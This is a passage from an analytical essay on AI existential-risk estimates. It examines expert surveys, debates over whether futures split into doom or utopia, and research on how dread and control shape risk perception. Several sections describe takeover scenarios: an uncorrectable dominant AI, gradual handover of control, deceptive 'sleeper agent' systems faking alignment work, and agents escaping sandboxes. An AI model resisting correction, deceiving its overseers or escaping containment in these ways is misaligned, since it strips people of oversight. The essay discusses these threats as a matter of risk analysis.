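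This makes any cluster at 50% suspect as evidence of two camps, including the one among the existential-risk leaders surveyed in 2026. Some of those leaders may have carefully concluded that the odds are even, while others may have chosen 50% to avoid giving an estimate. A follow-up question, such as whether they would be surprised to learn that the true figure was 10%, could distinguish the two groups.

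### Asking researchers what worries them most

A University College London survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities. The team sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* that only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

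Some neighboring categories also belong at least partly to the existential-risk debate. Another 4.0% of answers mentioned alignment and control, and 1.0% mentioned disempowerment. Including them brings the total to at most 8.4%, since some answers may fall into more than one category.

This is compatible with a median p(doom) of 5%. Suppose a hundred researchers each think that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 95% chance of flooding politics with misinformation. Their median p(doom) would be 5%, but if asked what worries them most, all of them might well name misinformation, leaving existential risk with a score of zero.

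AI Impacts' respondents show the same combination within one survey. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. Yet most participants gave extremely bad long-run outcomes at least a 5% chance.

So the subtitle goes too far. The open question usefully shows that few researchers think of extinction first, which a survey that raises the subject itself can't show. But it doesn't measure how likely respondents think their other worries are. Its sample isn't obviously better, either. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey.

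### Who answers, and who refuses

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected in particular to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. If enough people like Dietterich refuse, the survey's median risk estimate will be too high.

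AI Impacts answers that few people had the chance to refuse on these grounds. The invitation didn't mention risk, 95% of those who started the survey reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. But these figures leave out 492 people, including Dietterich, who opened the survey and answered nothing. AI Impacts points out that they could see only the first three pages without answering, and that extinction came up only on the third.

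Of the people who answered, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even on the extreme assumption that all 492 who did not answer would have given less than 5%, the share would drop only to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%.

The roughly 15,000 people who received the email but never opened the survey are a larger source of uncertainty. If only 48% of all non-respondents would have given at least 5%, compared with 58% of respondents, the median for the whole field would fall below 5%, perhaps to 2% or 3%. The exact headline number is therefore fragile, but non-respondents would have to differ much more from respondents to show that the typical researcher sees practically no danger.

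The limited evidence on non-respondents suggests that they differ a bit from respondents. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who answered and 589 who didn't. Women and people working in industry were underrepresented among respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, had guessed that junior people would be overrepresented. The lower response rate among highly cited authors seems to have had little effect on the estimates, since 59% of those who answered gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, almost the same as everyone else. The share was 48% among people with twenty or more years in their current field.

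AI Impacts' best argument against selection bias is that respondents who had discussed the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines at most a few times had the same 5% median as everybody else, so activists can't be responsible for it. I find this convincing about selection. But people who have barely thought about a topic are the kind of people who would make up a number on the spot, so the same evidence makes it harder to dismiss the worry that respondents invented their answers.

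The tournament also had a selection problem. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the two groups' medians may therefore reflect which experts were willing to take part for months.

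### A panel of risk specialists

The choice of respondents and the wording both matter for the highest recent estimates, which come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed them all. For each of 24 risks they knew about, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

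The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, 21.5%. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%, about one-sixtieth of that.

Most of that contrast probably comes from how the studies defined catastrophe. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democratic norms was enough. A single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few high answers can pull up, while the tournament figure is a median. The response format may have contributed too, since a participant who had no idea and spread the points evenly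 over the five levels would put 20% on catastrophe. Some of the increase may also be a real change of mind, since three years of rapid AI progress separate the two studies.

The panel was not a cross-section of AI researchers. Some members nominated themselves through a public form or were suggested by a colleague, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. Participants also rated only the risks they specialized in, which may be the ones that worry them most, and they had no record of accurate forecasting. The study is useful for comparing risks with one another, but its percentages shouldn't be compared with p(doom) estimates.

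Participants in the study also gave a second set of estimates, which assumed that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 17% to 9% for misaligned AI. These specialists evidently think that institutions could prevent much of the danger, so their high estimates don't come from a belief that nothing can be done. The size of the reduction is less certain, because the study didn't define "pragmatic" and participants may have imagined different policies.

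## Could the outcomes themselves be mostly very good or very bad?

Better survey questions would give cleaner numbers, but they would not show whether outcomes between the extremes are likely. People who expect either ruin or something near utopia may be right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set many of the terms of this debate, wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term future, calls this view Dichotomy. Under its strict definition, much of the probability lies near zero value, much lies near some very high value, little lies in between, and nothing anyone does can move the outcome out of those two clusters.

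The answer matters for policy. Forethought imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make future civilization 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. If Dichotomy is true, this trade-off can't arise, because no future is merely 5% worse than another. If futures vary continuously, the world government would lose about five times as much value as it saves.

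### The case for two peaks

The argument starts from the idea that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) traces this to Bostrom's claims that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, and that almost any open-ended goal gives a system reasons to protect itself, keep its goals intact, acquire resources and improve its technology. A system far more capable than people would therefore push the world a long way toward its goal, whatever that was.

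Control could also be all or nothing if one AI system comes to dominate, because people either can still change what that system does or can't. Bostrom argued that the first system to pull far enough ahead could stop any rival from catching up. Growiec and Prettner add an economic reason to expect this. Anyone can copy software perfectly at almost no cost and run it on all the available hardware, so a small lead in intelligence can compound until one system dominates.

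Losing control would also be hard to undo. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a system that had taken over would not let anyone correct it, and its abilities would grow faster than those of the humans trying to regain control. Growiec and Prettner conclude, following Yudkowsky and Soares, that developers must get the system's goals right on the "first critical try".

Yudkowsky had already argued in 2009 that getting the goals nearly right is not enough. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to repeat the same thing. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery or friendship but not care whether it had discovered anything or had any friends. He thought there was more than one value whose absence alone could ruin the future, but he did not think this was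 true of every value.

These steps explain why many futures might end up near zero, but not why the others should gather near the maximum. Bostrom suggested that sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible course over time. Forethought compares this to the way an object that comes close enough to a planet falls the rest of the way under gravity. On this view, a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve about 90%.

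### Partly aligned systems and rivals

The claim that capable systems magnify their goals assumes that they have definite goals. In March 2023, Scott Alexander questioned this assumption in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, because the AIs of the time were bundles of heuristics that mostly did what people asked. He expected many generations of partly aligned systems, some as smart as the greatest human scientists, before any AI could kill everyone by itself. Those systems might solve the alignment problem or prepare defenses.

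Alexander expected humanity to die if AIs began to pursue a single goal consistently at about the level of a very clever human, and to muddle through if that happened only far above that level. He wrote that his argument could fail if some of the helpful systems were "sleeper agents" that hid their real goals and handed over an alignment solution that looked convincing but didn't work. He was also optimistic partly because AIs weren't smart enough to escape their sandboxes. By 2026 agents had done so several times, though that is still far short of inventing a superweapon.

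His example of an imperfect AI shows how outcomes between very good and very bad could become more likely. Developers train a robot to make cake, but its actual goal is a strange function of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies the function 94%, and some useless crystal satisfies it 99.9%. The robot could ally with another misaligned machine against humanity. It could also side with humanity against that machine and offer to split the Earth, half for a human utopia and half for crystals. By most measures, that split would be close to the middle of the scale.

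Growiec and Prettner doubt that rivalry would help. They expect one system to win eventually, and think humans would do badly even if several remained in balance, because machines would still hold the power and the resources. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a reason a division might last. An army attacking another star system would have to cross light-years in plain view, and at the speeds needed, a cloud of dust could destroy it. He thinks it more likely than not, though far from certain, that star systems will be easier to defend than to attack. In that case, the groups that first settled space could keep their shares indefinitely.

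Forethought considers this possibility one of the best reasons to reject Dichotomy. If some groups use their share well and others waste it, the total can be any fraction of the maximum. The objection is strongest when there are only a few groups. One reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, pointed out that differences among a very large number of independent territories would average out. Most futures in which humanity survived would then have similar totals, and extinction would form a separate cluster. The distribution would again have two peaks, but the upper one could just as well be at 20% of the maximum as at 90%.

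*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* argues against two peaks on the basis of both partial alignment and rivalry. Its author thinks that alignment may be fairly easy and that people will be able to trade with AIs, but doubts that humanity would use aligned AI for the most ambitious purpose, which is to work out what people would want if they knew and understood far more, and then act on it. The author therefore expects a future that is good but not optimized. These points, which the author calls a "quick and dirty list", are more a forecast than an argument, but they are a useful reminder that solving alignment does not guarantee utopia.

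### Slow adoption and gradual loss of control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both treat it as a separate species, autonomous and possibly superintelligent. They compared it instead to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting on their own.

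By late 2026 they were giving more attention to the possibility that AI could automate AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation, so cures will arrive only as fast as the testing system allows. They also observe that AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years share an assumption with some of the industry's harshest critics, that a superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. This helps explain why hopes of utopia and fears of doom so often go together, since both extremes seem more plausible to someone who leaves out everything that slows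 AI down.

There is some evidence that writers on AI risk leave these things out. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found few that considered infrastructure, politics, the power of large technology companies or the ability of societies to respond. They ran their search in September 2024 and excluded books and blogs, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky made much of their case, so the review is a better guide to academic journals than to the whole debate. A scenario that omits institutions is also incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

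Kapoor and colleagues also report early tests in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This suggests that AI couldn't yet run the whole research process, but it is weak evidence about what agents could do even a few years later.

Slow adoption of AI would delay outcomes, but they could still end up very good or very bad. It would make moderate outcomes more likely only if people used the extra time to correct mistakes, spread power more widely or build defenses. Kapoor and colleagues recommend doing this, and call resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks. It is unclear whether governments and companies will act on that advice.

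Slow adoption could even lead to disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner describe a takeover in which organizations hand control to AI rather than having it seized. A company lets AI make its decisions to cut costs, and its competitors must do the same or lose customers. Armies face even stronger pressure. Each choice makes sense for the organization that makes it, but if these choices are repeated across the economy, people end up unable to take the decisions back. For a long time, humans would control some things and machines others, and the outcome would look neither very good nor very bad. That state would be temporary, however, if competition kept pushing in the same direction.

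Gradual disempowerment is therefore a good objection to the idea that humanity keeps or loses control at one decisive moment, but a weak objection to the idea that outcomes would be mostly very good or very bad. It is also a problem for people who count on warning signs, because a society that gave up control step by step might never have a disaster that prompted it to stop.

### What irreversible change would preserve

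The claim that some changes would be permanent is hard to dismiss. MacAskill describes how a dominant government could use AI to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AI to enforce the constitution, give that AI authority over the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. From time to time it would load the original version to check that later ones hadn't drifted. Past regimes changed partly because rulers died and their successors had other ideas, but a ruler like Stalin could avoid both problems if he were uploaded and staffed the government with copies of himself.

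But a permanent outcome need not be extreme, because the same machinery would preserve an excellent, terrible or mediocre constitution equally well. Forethought gives the example of an immortal dictator, whose society could be anything from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wants. Moral arguments might not improve matters, because the dictator might not care what is right, or might avoid hearing the arguments for fear of being persuaded.

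Permanence also conflicts with Bostrom's reason for expecting a peak near the maximum, which is that decent civilizations improve until they are close to the best possible. That improvement requires time and the freedom to change. Locking in a decent but flawed arrangement early would end it and leave the world permanently in the middle. Permanence therefore strengthens the case for the bad peak, where a harmful system prevents correction, and weakens the case for the good one.

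A defender of two peaks can reply that permanent but mediocre arrangements are rare. Another reader of *Against Maxipok* proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most of the things people could lock in that lead away from the best outcomes leave the future with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. Most of the mediocre constitutions would then belong to the lower peak. This version allows exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a good civilization and a wasteful one, and is much easier to believe than the strict definition. Whether it is true depends on how fragile value is.

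### Fragile values and the good peak

If a small error in an AI's values can ruin the future, a small error in human values might do the same. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse develop this worry in *Better Futures*. People could stay in control, become extremely rich and get most of what they want, yet still make a grave moral mistake without noticing. They might treat conscious digital beings as property, or fill the future with machines that feel bliss but have no friends, freedom or understanding. Filling the future with such machines would be an enormous waste if friendship and understanding matter, but if only pleasure matters, it may be wasteful not to create them.

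They illustrate the problem with a simple model in which the future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, doing well on four doesn't help much if the fifth is near zero. The average value is (1/2)⁵, or about 3% of the maximum, and the median is just under 1%. A future better than three quarters of the others reaches only 3.4%, and fewer than one in a thousand gets above 50%.

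This distribution has one peak, at the bottom, and a thin tail toward the top, so fragile values alone don't produce two peaks. The factors would also have to rise and fall together. Suppose a single cause, such as whether the people or machines in charge look for moral errors and fix them, set all five factors at 0.98 or all five at 0.1. The future would then be worth either 90% or 0.001% of the maximum. The factors are independent in the model by assumption, so its results aren't evidence about which case is more realistic.

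It also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. The essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, since it is easy to imagine a future with more suffering than happiness. Forethought argues that there is no limit to how bad such futures could be, because adding suffering always makes a terrible world worse. The range of outcomes would then have a long tail below zero, with no obvious reason for outcomes to cluster anywhere along it.

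Which peak an outcome belongs to also depends on what counts as the maximum value. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, wonderfully happy and free, on an Earth restored to natural paradise. This world is near the top of the scale if value levels off once things are going well. But if twice as many happy lives are twice as good, it is near the bottom, because a whole galaxy of such lives could be billions of times better.

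Some people go further and argue that the best use of a given amount of matter and energy is thousands of times better than any other likely use. Almost every future not devoted to that use would then count as close to worthless. Forethought examined the evidence, including reports of experiences so intense that people would give up years of life for them, and remained agnostic. This argument can produce a distribution of outcomes with two peaks, but a future near zero on this scale is very different from ruin. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be vastly better than the present.

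A person who is unsure which of these moral views is right should also average over them, which tends to put more probability in the middle. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a view on which 5% of the probability lies between the peaks, and a 50% chance to a view on which 60% does. The combined distribution has about a third of its probability in the middle. It may still have two peaks, but it no longer meets Forethought's strict definition. This doesn't apply to someone who thinks far more is at stake if the two-peaked view is true, because on a scale wide enough to fit those stakes, the other view's outcomes are all close to zero.

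MacAskill's own estimates allow for outcomes between doom and utopia. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects that if it survives, its future will be less than 10% as good as the best it could realistically achieve.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Forecasters can say more about this century than about the settlement of galaxies. In 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers regular surveys, considered two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

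The May and June survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered harms. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The next survey, in June and July, covered benefits, and its results appear in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The table gives the experts' median answers.

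| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts expect rapid progress to make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely, but also to add ten years to American lives. The three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and the experts expect that death toll to fall by 80% in the rapid scenario. Advanced economies have recently grown by about 2% a year, and the experts expect them to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid. They give a one-in-ten chance that growth will be at least 10%, which would double an economy in about seven years.

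Yet the typical forecast for rapid progress falls between very good and very bad. The experts expect people to rate their lives in 2040 at 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10, compared with 5.44 in 2025, however fast AI advances. Some cited the unequal distribution of the new wealth, or a loss of purpose, as reasons for the small gain. The experts also think serious but limited harms are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. If progress is rapid, they see a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

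Catastrophe and extraordinary success can both become more likely while most outcomes still fall between them. For example, outcomes under slow progress might follow a bell curve in which the worst 2% are catastrophes and the best 2% are extraordinary successes. If the curve becomes 1.6 times as wide while its center and both thresholds stay the same, each share rises to 10%. The other 80% of outcomes are still in between, and the curve still has one peak, in the middle.

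The panel's answers look more like a range of outcomes than a choice between two extremes. For 2050, under rapid progress, the medians are 5% for catastrophe and 10% for growth of at least 10%, which leaves roughly 85% for everything else. That figure is rough because medians from separate questions don't add up to any one person's outcome distribution, and some forecasters surely hold more extreme views. But it agrees with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, most of whom gave some weight to both extremes.

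Someone who believes in two peaks could fairly reply that the panel was forecasting AI that matches or surpasses the best humans, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument is about systems far beyond them. The AI the panel considered might be only a stage on the way to those systems. The definition of catastrophe also excludes disempowerment without mass death, so a world in which humans live to 95 but decide nothing would count as a success on the health questions. The forecasts are good evidence against a rapid split into doom and utopia in the next few decades, but much weaker evidence about the eventual outcome.

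### What two peaks would require

The distribution of final outcomes would have two peaks only if one set of goals came to direct nearly all of the world's resources, or if the groups sharing those resources succeeded or failed together. If resources stayed divided between good and wasteful uses, the total value would fall somewhere in the middle. Most flawed arrangements would also have to be either nearly worthless or correctable. Finally, where people or well-aligned machines stayed in charge, they would have to find their moral mistakes before making them permanent.

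Another reader of *Against Maxipok* suggested a possible link between these conditions. In this view, the value of the future depends mostly on whether humanity sets up a thorough process for deciding what to do with it, and on the share of all resources that process governs. Resources outside the process would achieve very little, because there are so many ways to go wrong. The distribution of outcomes will have two peaks if the share is usually close to everything or nothing, but not if it is often a third or a half. Nobody has good evidence about this share, so it is too early to be confident in either shape.

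Even if all the conditions held, people could still agree on the odds, but any disagreement about control would have a larger effect on how much value they expect. Suppose one person puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10% and another puts it at 90%. If losing control destroys all value and keeping it secures the maximum, the first expects 90% of the maximum and the second expects 10%, a gap of 80 points. If losing control instead leaves 40% of the maximum on average and keeping it yields 60%, they expect 58% and 42%, a gap of 16 points.

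## How do control and dread affect judgments of risk?

If feelings of control or dread change people's estimates of AI risk, psychology could explain part of the gap between the lowest and highest p(doom) estimates. Psychologists have studied control and dread since the 1970s, mostly by asking the public about hazards such as nuclear power, smoking and cars. They have shown that people tend to dread hazards they consider uncontrollable. It is much less clear whether either feeling changes the probability a person would give.

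### From accident records to ratings

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much technological risk society accepts. He assumed that people's past behavior revealed their preferences, and compared deaths with benefits for several activities. He concluded that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as the use of electric power. He also suggested that the acceptable risk grows with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

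A reanalysis did not support these numbers well. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's own data and got a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about six for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve had only three data points once they left out natural hazards, which have no benefit to measure. The two curves also crossed, so no single ratio separates voluntary from involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control plays an important part in whether people accept a risk. But people can accept a risk without thinking it small, as when a skier knows the exact accident rate and goes anyway.

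Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge risks directly, because accident records can't show what people believed about a risk when they took it. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), they recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization. Some judged the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, by giving the least risky item a score of 10 and scoring the others in proportion. The rest judged benefits in the same way.

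Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. They judged whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm follows, how well those exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, how new it is, and how far a person can control it. They also judged whether the hazard kills many people at once, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Researchers call this approach the psychometric paradigm.

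Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The average ratings put the 30 items in much the same order of riskiness as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

### How ratings combine into "dread"

After researchers average everyone's answers, each hazard has nine scores, many of which rise and fall together. For instance, when people consider a hazard new, they also tend to think that those exposed to it know little about it. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying scores, called factors, that can reproduce most of this pattern. A rating's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two.

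Two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the nine ratings in 1978 and for 84% in 2013. Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987) made them famous as "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Hazards that score high on the unknown factor are new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm and poorly understood. Hazards that score high on the dread factor are uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and their risks and benefits fall on different people.

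The loadings on the dread factor differed between the two studies:

| Rating | Loading in 1978 | Loading in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Dreaded | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Catastrophic | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Fatal | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Involuntary | 0.03 | 0.65 |

People's ratings of hazards as "uncontrollable" and "dreaded" were about as closely related in 1978 as in 2013, although control seems to have become part of dread only later. Multiplying the two ratings' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives a correlation of 0.70 in 1978 and 0.72 in 2013. The loadings can change while the correlation stays the same because a statistician can rotate the factors without changing how the ratings relate to each other, just as one can turn the axes of a map without moving the places on it.

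A hazard's score on the dread factor already includes its rating for control, so lack of control and dread are not independent causes of perceived risk. If a study found that people with high dread scores for AI also had a high p(doom), the cause might be fear, a belief that nobody could stop the AI, or the number of deaths they had in mind.

"Control" also has a narrow meaning in these two studies. Participants judged how far someone exposed to the hazard could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". LeCun and Yampolskiy might both give a hostile superintelligence the lowest rating on that scale. They disagree about whether engineers can prevent such a system from arising, which the scale does not measure.

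### What the nuclear power ratings showed

Nuclear power was the paradigm's most famous case. In 1978, the League of Women Voters group ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, as did a group of students, while a small group of professional risk assessors put it 20th. In 2013 it came second, behind handguns. These were its average ratings that year, compared with those of motor vehicles:

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Average of all 30 |
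|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Controllable by personal skill | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Catastrophic | 6.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Likely to be fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

Of the 30 items, people judged nuclear power the least controllable, the most involuntary, the most dreaded and the most likely to be fatal. Only commercial aviation seemed more catastrophic, and only slightly. Cars kill far more Americans, but people thought they could keep themselves fairly safe by driving well.

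The original team's follow-up work suggests that dread did not make people overestimate the chance of dying from nuclear power. The League members had called it the riskiest technology, but when asked how many Americans each of the 30 items would kill in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure, typically about 20. They gave about 28,000 for motor vehicles. For a particularly disastrous year, they multiplied the nuclear figure by about 100, which still left it well below the toll from cars.

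People evidently judge how risky something is differently from how likely it is to kill. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, argues that perceived risk depends mostly on how severe an accident would be, and that probability hardly matters once it is above some low threshold. He also cites research in which people who defined risk by its consequences gave higher risk ratings than people who defined it by probability.

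Someone could therefore honestly call AI the greatest risk humanity faces and still give extinction a 1% chance. Dread could explain the first judgment without affecting the probability estimate. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would also find it hard not to rate it high on dread, because extinction is by definition catastrophic, fatal and involuntary.

### Do the ratings explain individual judgments?

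Sjöberg became the paradigm's most persistent critic. He objected mainly that Fischhoff and colleagues had analyzed averages. Their ratings explained 60% or more of the variation in average perceived risk, but only about 20% when researchers used each person's own answers.

Averaging ratings across people can greatly increase the share of variance that a theory explains. Suppose that people share a common view of which hazards are risky, but that individual quirks add four times as much variance as the common view. A theory that captured the common view perfectly would explain 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in individual ratings. If researchers average the answers of 75 people, the variance due to quirks falls from 4 to about 0.05, and the same theory explains 95% of the variance in the averaged ratings.

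Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) defended the paradigm in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*. They agreed that averaging inflates the results, but pointed out that most studies without averaging had also changed the question. The original researchers asked why nuclear power seems riskier than bicycles, while later researchers mostly asked why one person thinks nuclear power is riskier than another person does. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) concluded that the paradigm can help with the second question too, and explains individual differences better than its critics had thought. However, the two factors in that study were catastrophic potential and social and personal exposure, not control.

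The second question is the relevant one for p(doom), because AI experts disagree about a single hazard. Even a complete explanation of why people fear AI more than bicycles would not explain why some experts fear AI more than others do.

Sjöberg also suspected that the paradigm reversed cause and effect, and that people may dread a hazard because they have concluded that it is dangerous. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he added that the many successful replications prove little because nearly all of them used the same misleading method. This criticism also applies to the 2013 study, which averaged its data too. Only an experiment that changed people's feelings but not their information could settle whether dread causes people to judge a hazard as risky or results from that judgment.

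There is little evidence that control by itself lowers perceived risk. In 1978, average ratings of control and risk were almost unrelated across the 30 hazards, with a correlation of −0.04. People thought that individuals could do a lot to avoid the dangers of handguns and smoking, for example, but also that both killed many people. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight ratings constant, the more controllable hazards were even rated as riskier, though this result is fragile because they had only 30 hazards and the nine ratings overlap heavily.

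A Korean survey also found no clear effect. Kwon, Yoo and Song (2020), in *Korean Consumers’ Recognition of Risks Depending on the Provision of Safety Information*, asked 600 adults about household chemicals, which had worried many Koreans since a toxic humidifier disinfectant killed large numbers of people. Perceived control had no significant effect on perceived risk once the researchers allowed for fear, familiarity and other ratings. After reading how to use the products safely, the same people rated the risks as more controllable but also greater. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the advice caused the increase, though safety instructions may well remind people of what could go wrong.

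### Feeling in control

Studies of optimistic bias, the tendency to think bad events are more likely to happen to other people, provide better evidence that control matters. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than others to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. For bad events, the bias was larger when students thought people could control the outcome.

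Weinstein suspected that students thought about their own advantages and forgot that others had them too. In a second experiment, he showed students lists of the factors that their peers expected to help their own chances. The students' optimism fell but did not disappear.

Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002) combined 27 independent samples in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* and confirmed that people who feel more control show more optimistic bias, the tendency to judge one's own risk as lower than other people's. The strength of the link depended on participants' nationality, whether they were students, how much risk they actually faced and how researchers measured the bias. A review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, found that perceived control seems to affect mainly people's estimates of their own risk,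 rather than of other people's.

Sjöberg found the same pattern in Sweden. People rate most risks as smaller for themselves than for others, and the gap is widest where they feel most in control, so it is large for smoking and small for nuclear power. Information technology was unusual in that Swedes surveyed in 1999 saw computer-related risks mainly as risks to other people, apparently because they thought they could protect themselves.

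Some of the apparent optimism may not be bias. Suppose one person in ten has a 41% chance of getting an illness and the other nine each have a 1% chance. The average is 5%, so nine people out of ten are right to call their own risk below average. If those nine rate their risk relative to the average as −1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the tenth person answers +3, the group's mean is −0.6, which looks too optimistic even though nobody has made a mistake.

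In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) ran five studies that controlled for such statistical effects and found no remaining optimism. In some of them, people gave higher probabilities to severe outcomes than to neutral ones. By contrast, FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful 2020 repeat of another Weinstein study, though the effect, at 0.40 standard deviations, was weaker than in the original. A replication that uses the original kind of comparison can confirm the pattern without ruling out the statistical explanation.

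People who feel in control of a risk may expect less harm because their risk really is lower. A careful driver, for example, may be right to expect fewer accidents than average. The link between feeling in control and expecting less harm is therefore evidence of bias only if researchers know the person's real risk, or change the feeling of control without changing the risk.

In 1975, Ellen Langer published experiments on the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence an outcome that depends on chance. She sold $1 lottery tickets to office workers, some of whom chose their ticket while others were given one. Before the draw, they were asked how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer argued that choice, practice and competition make a game of chance feel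 like a game of skill.

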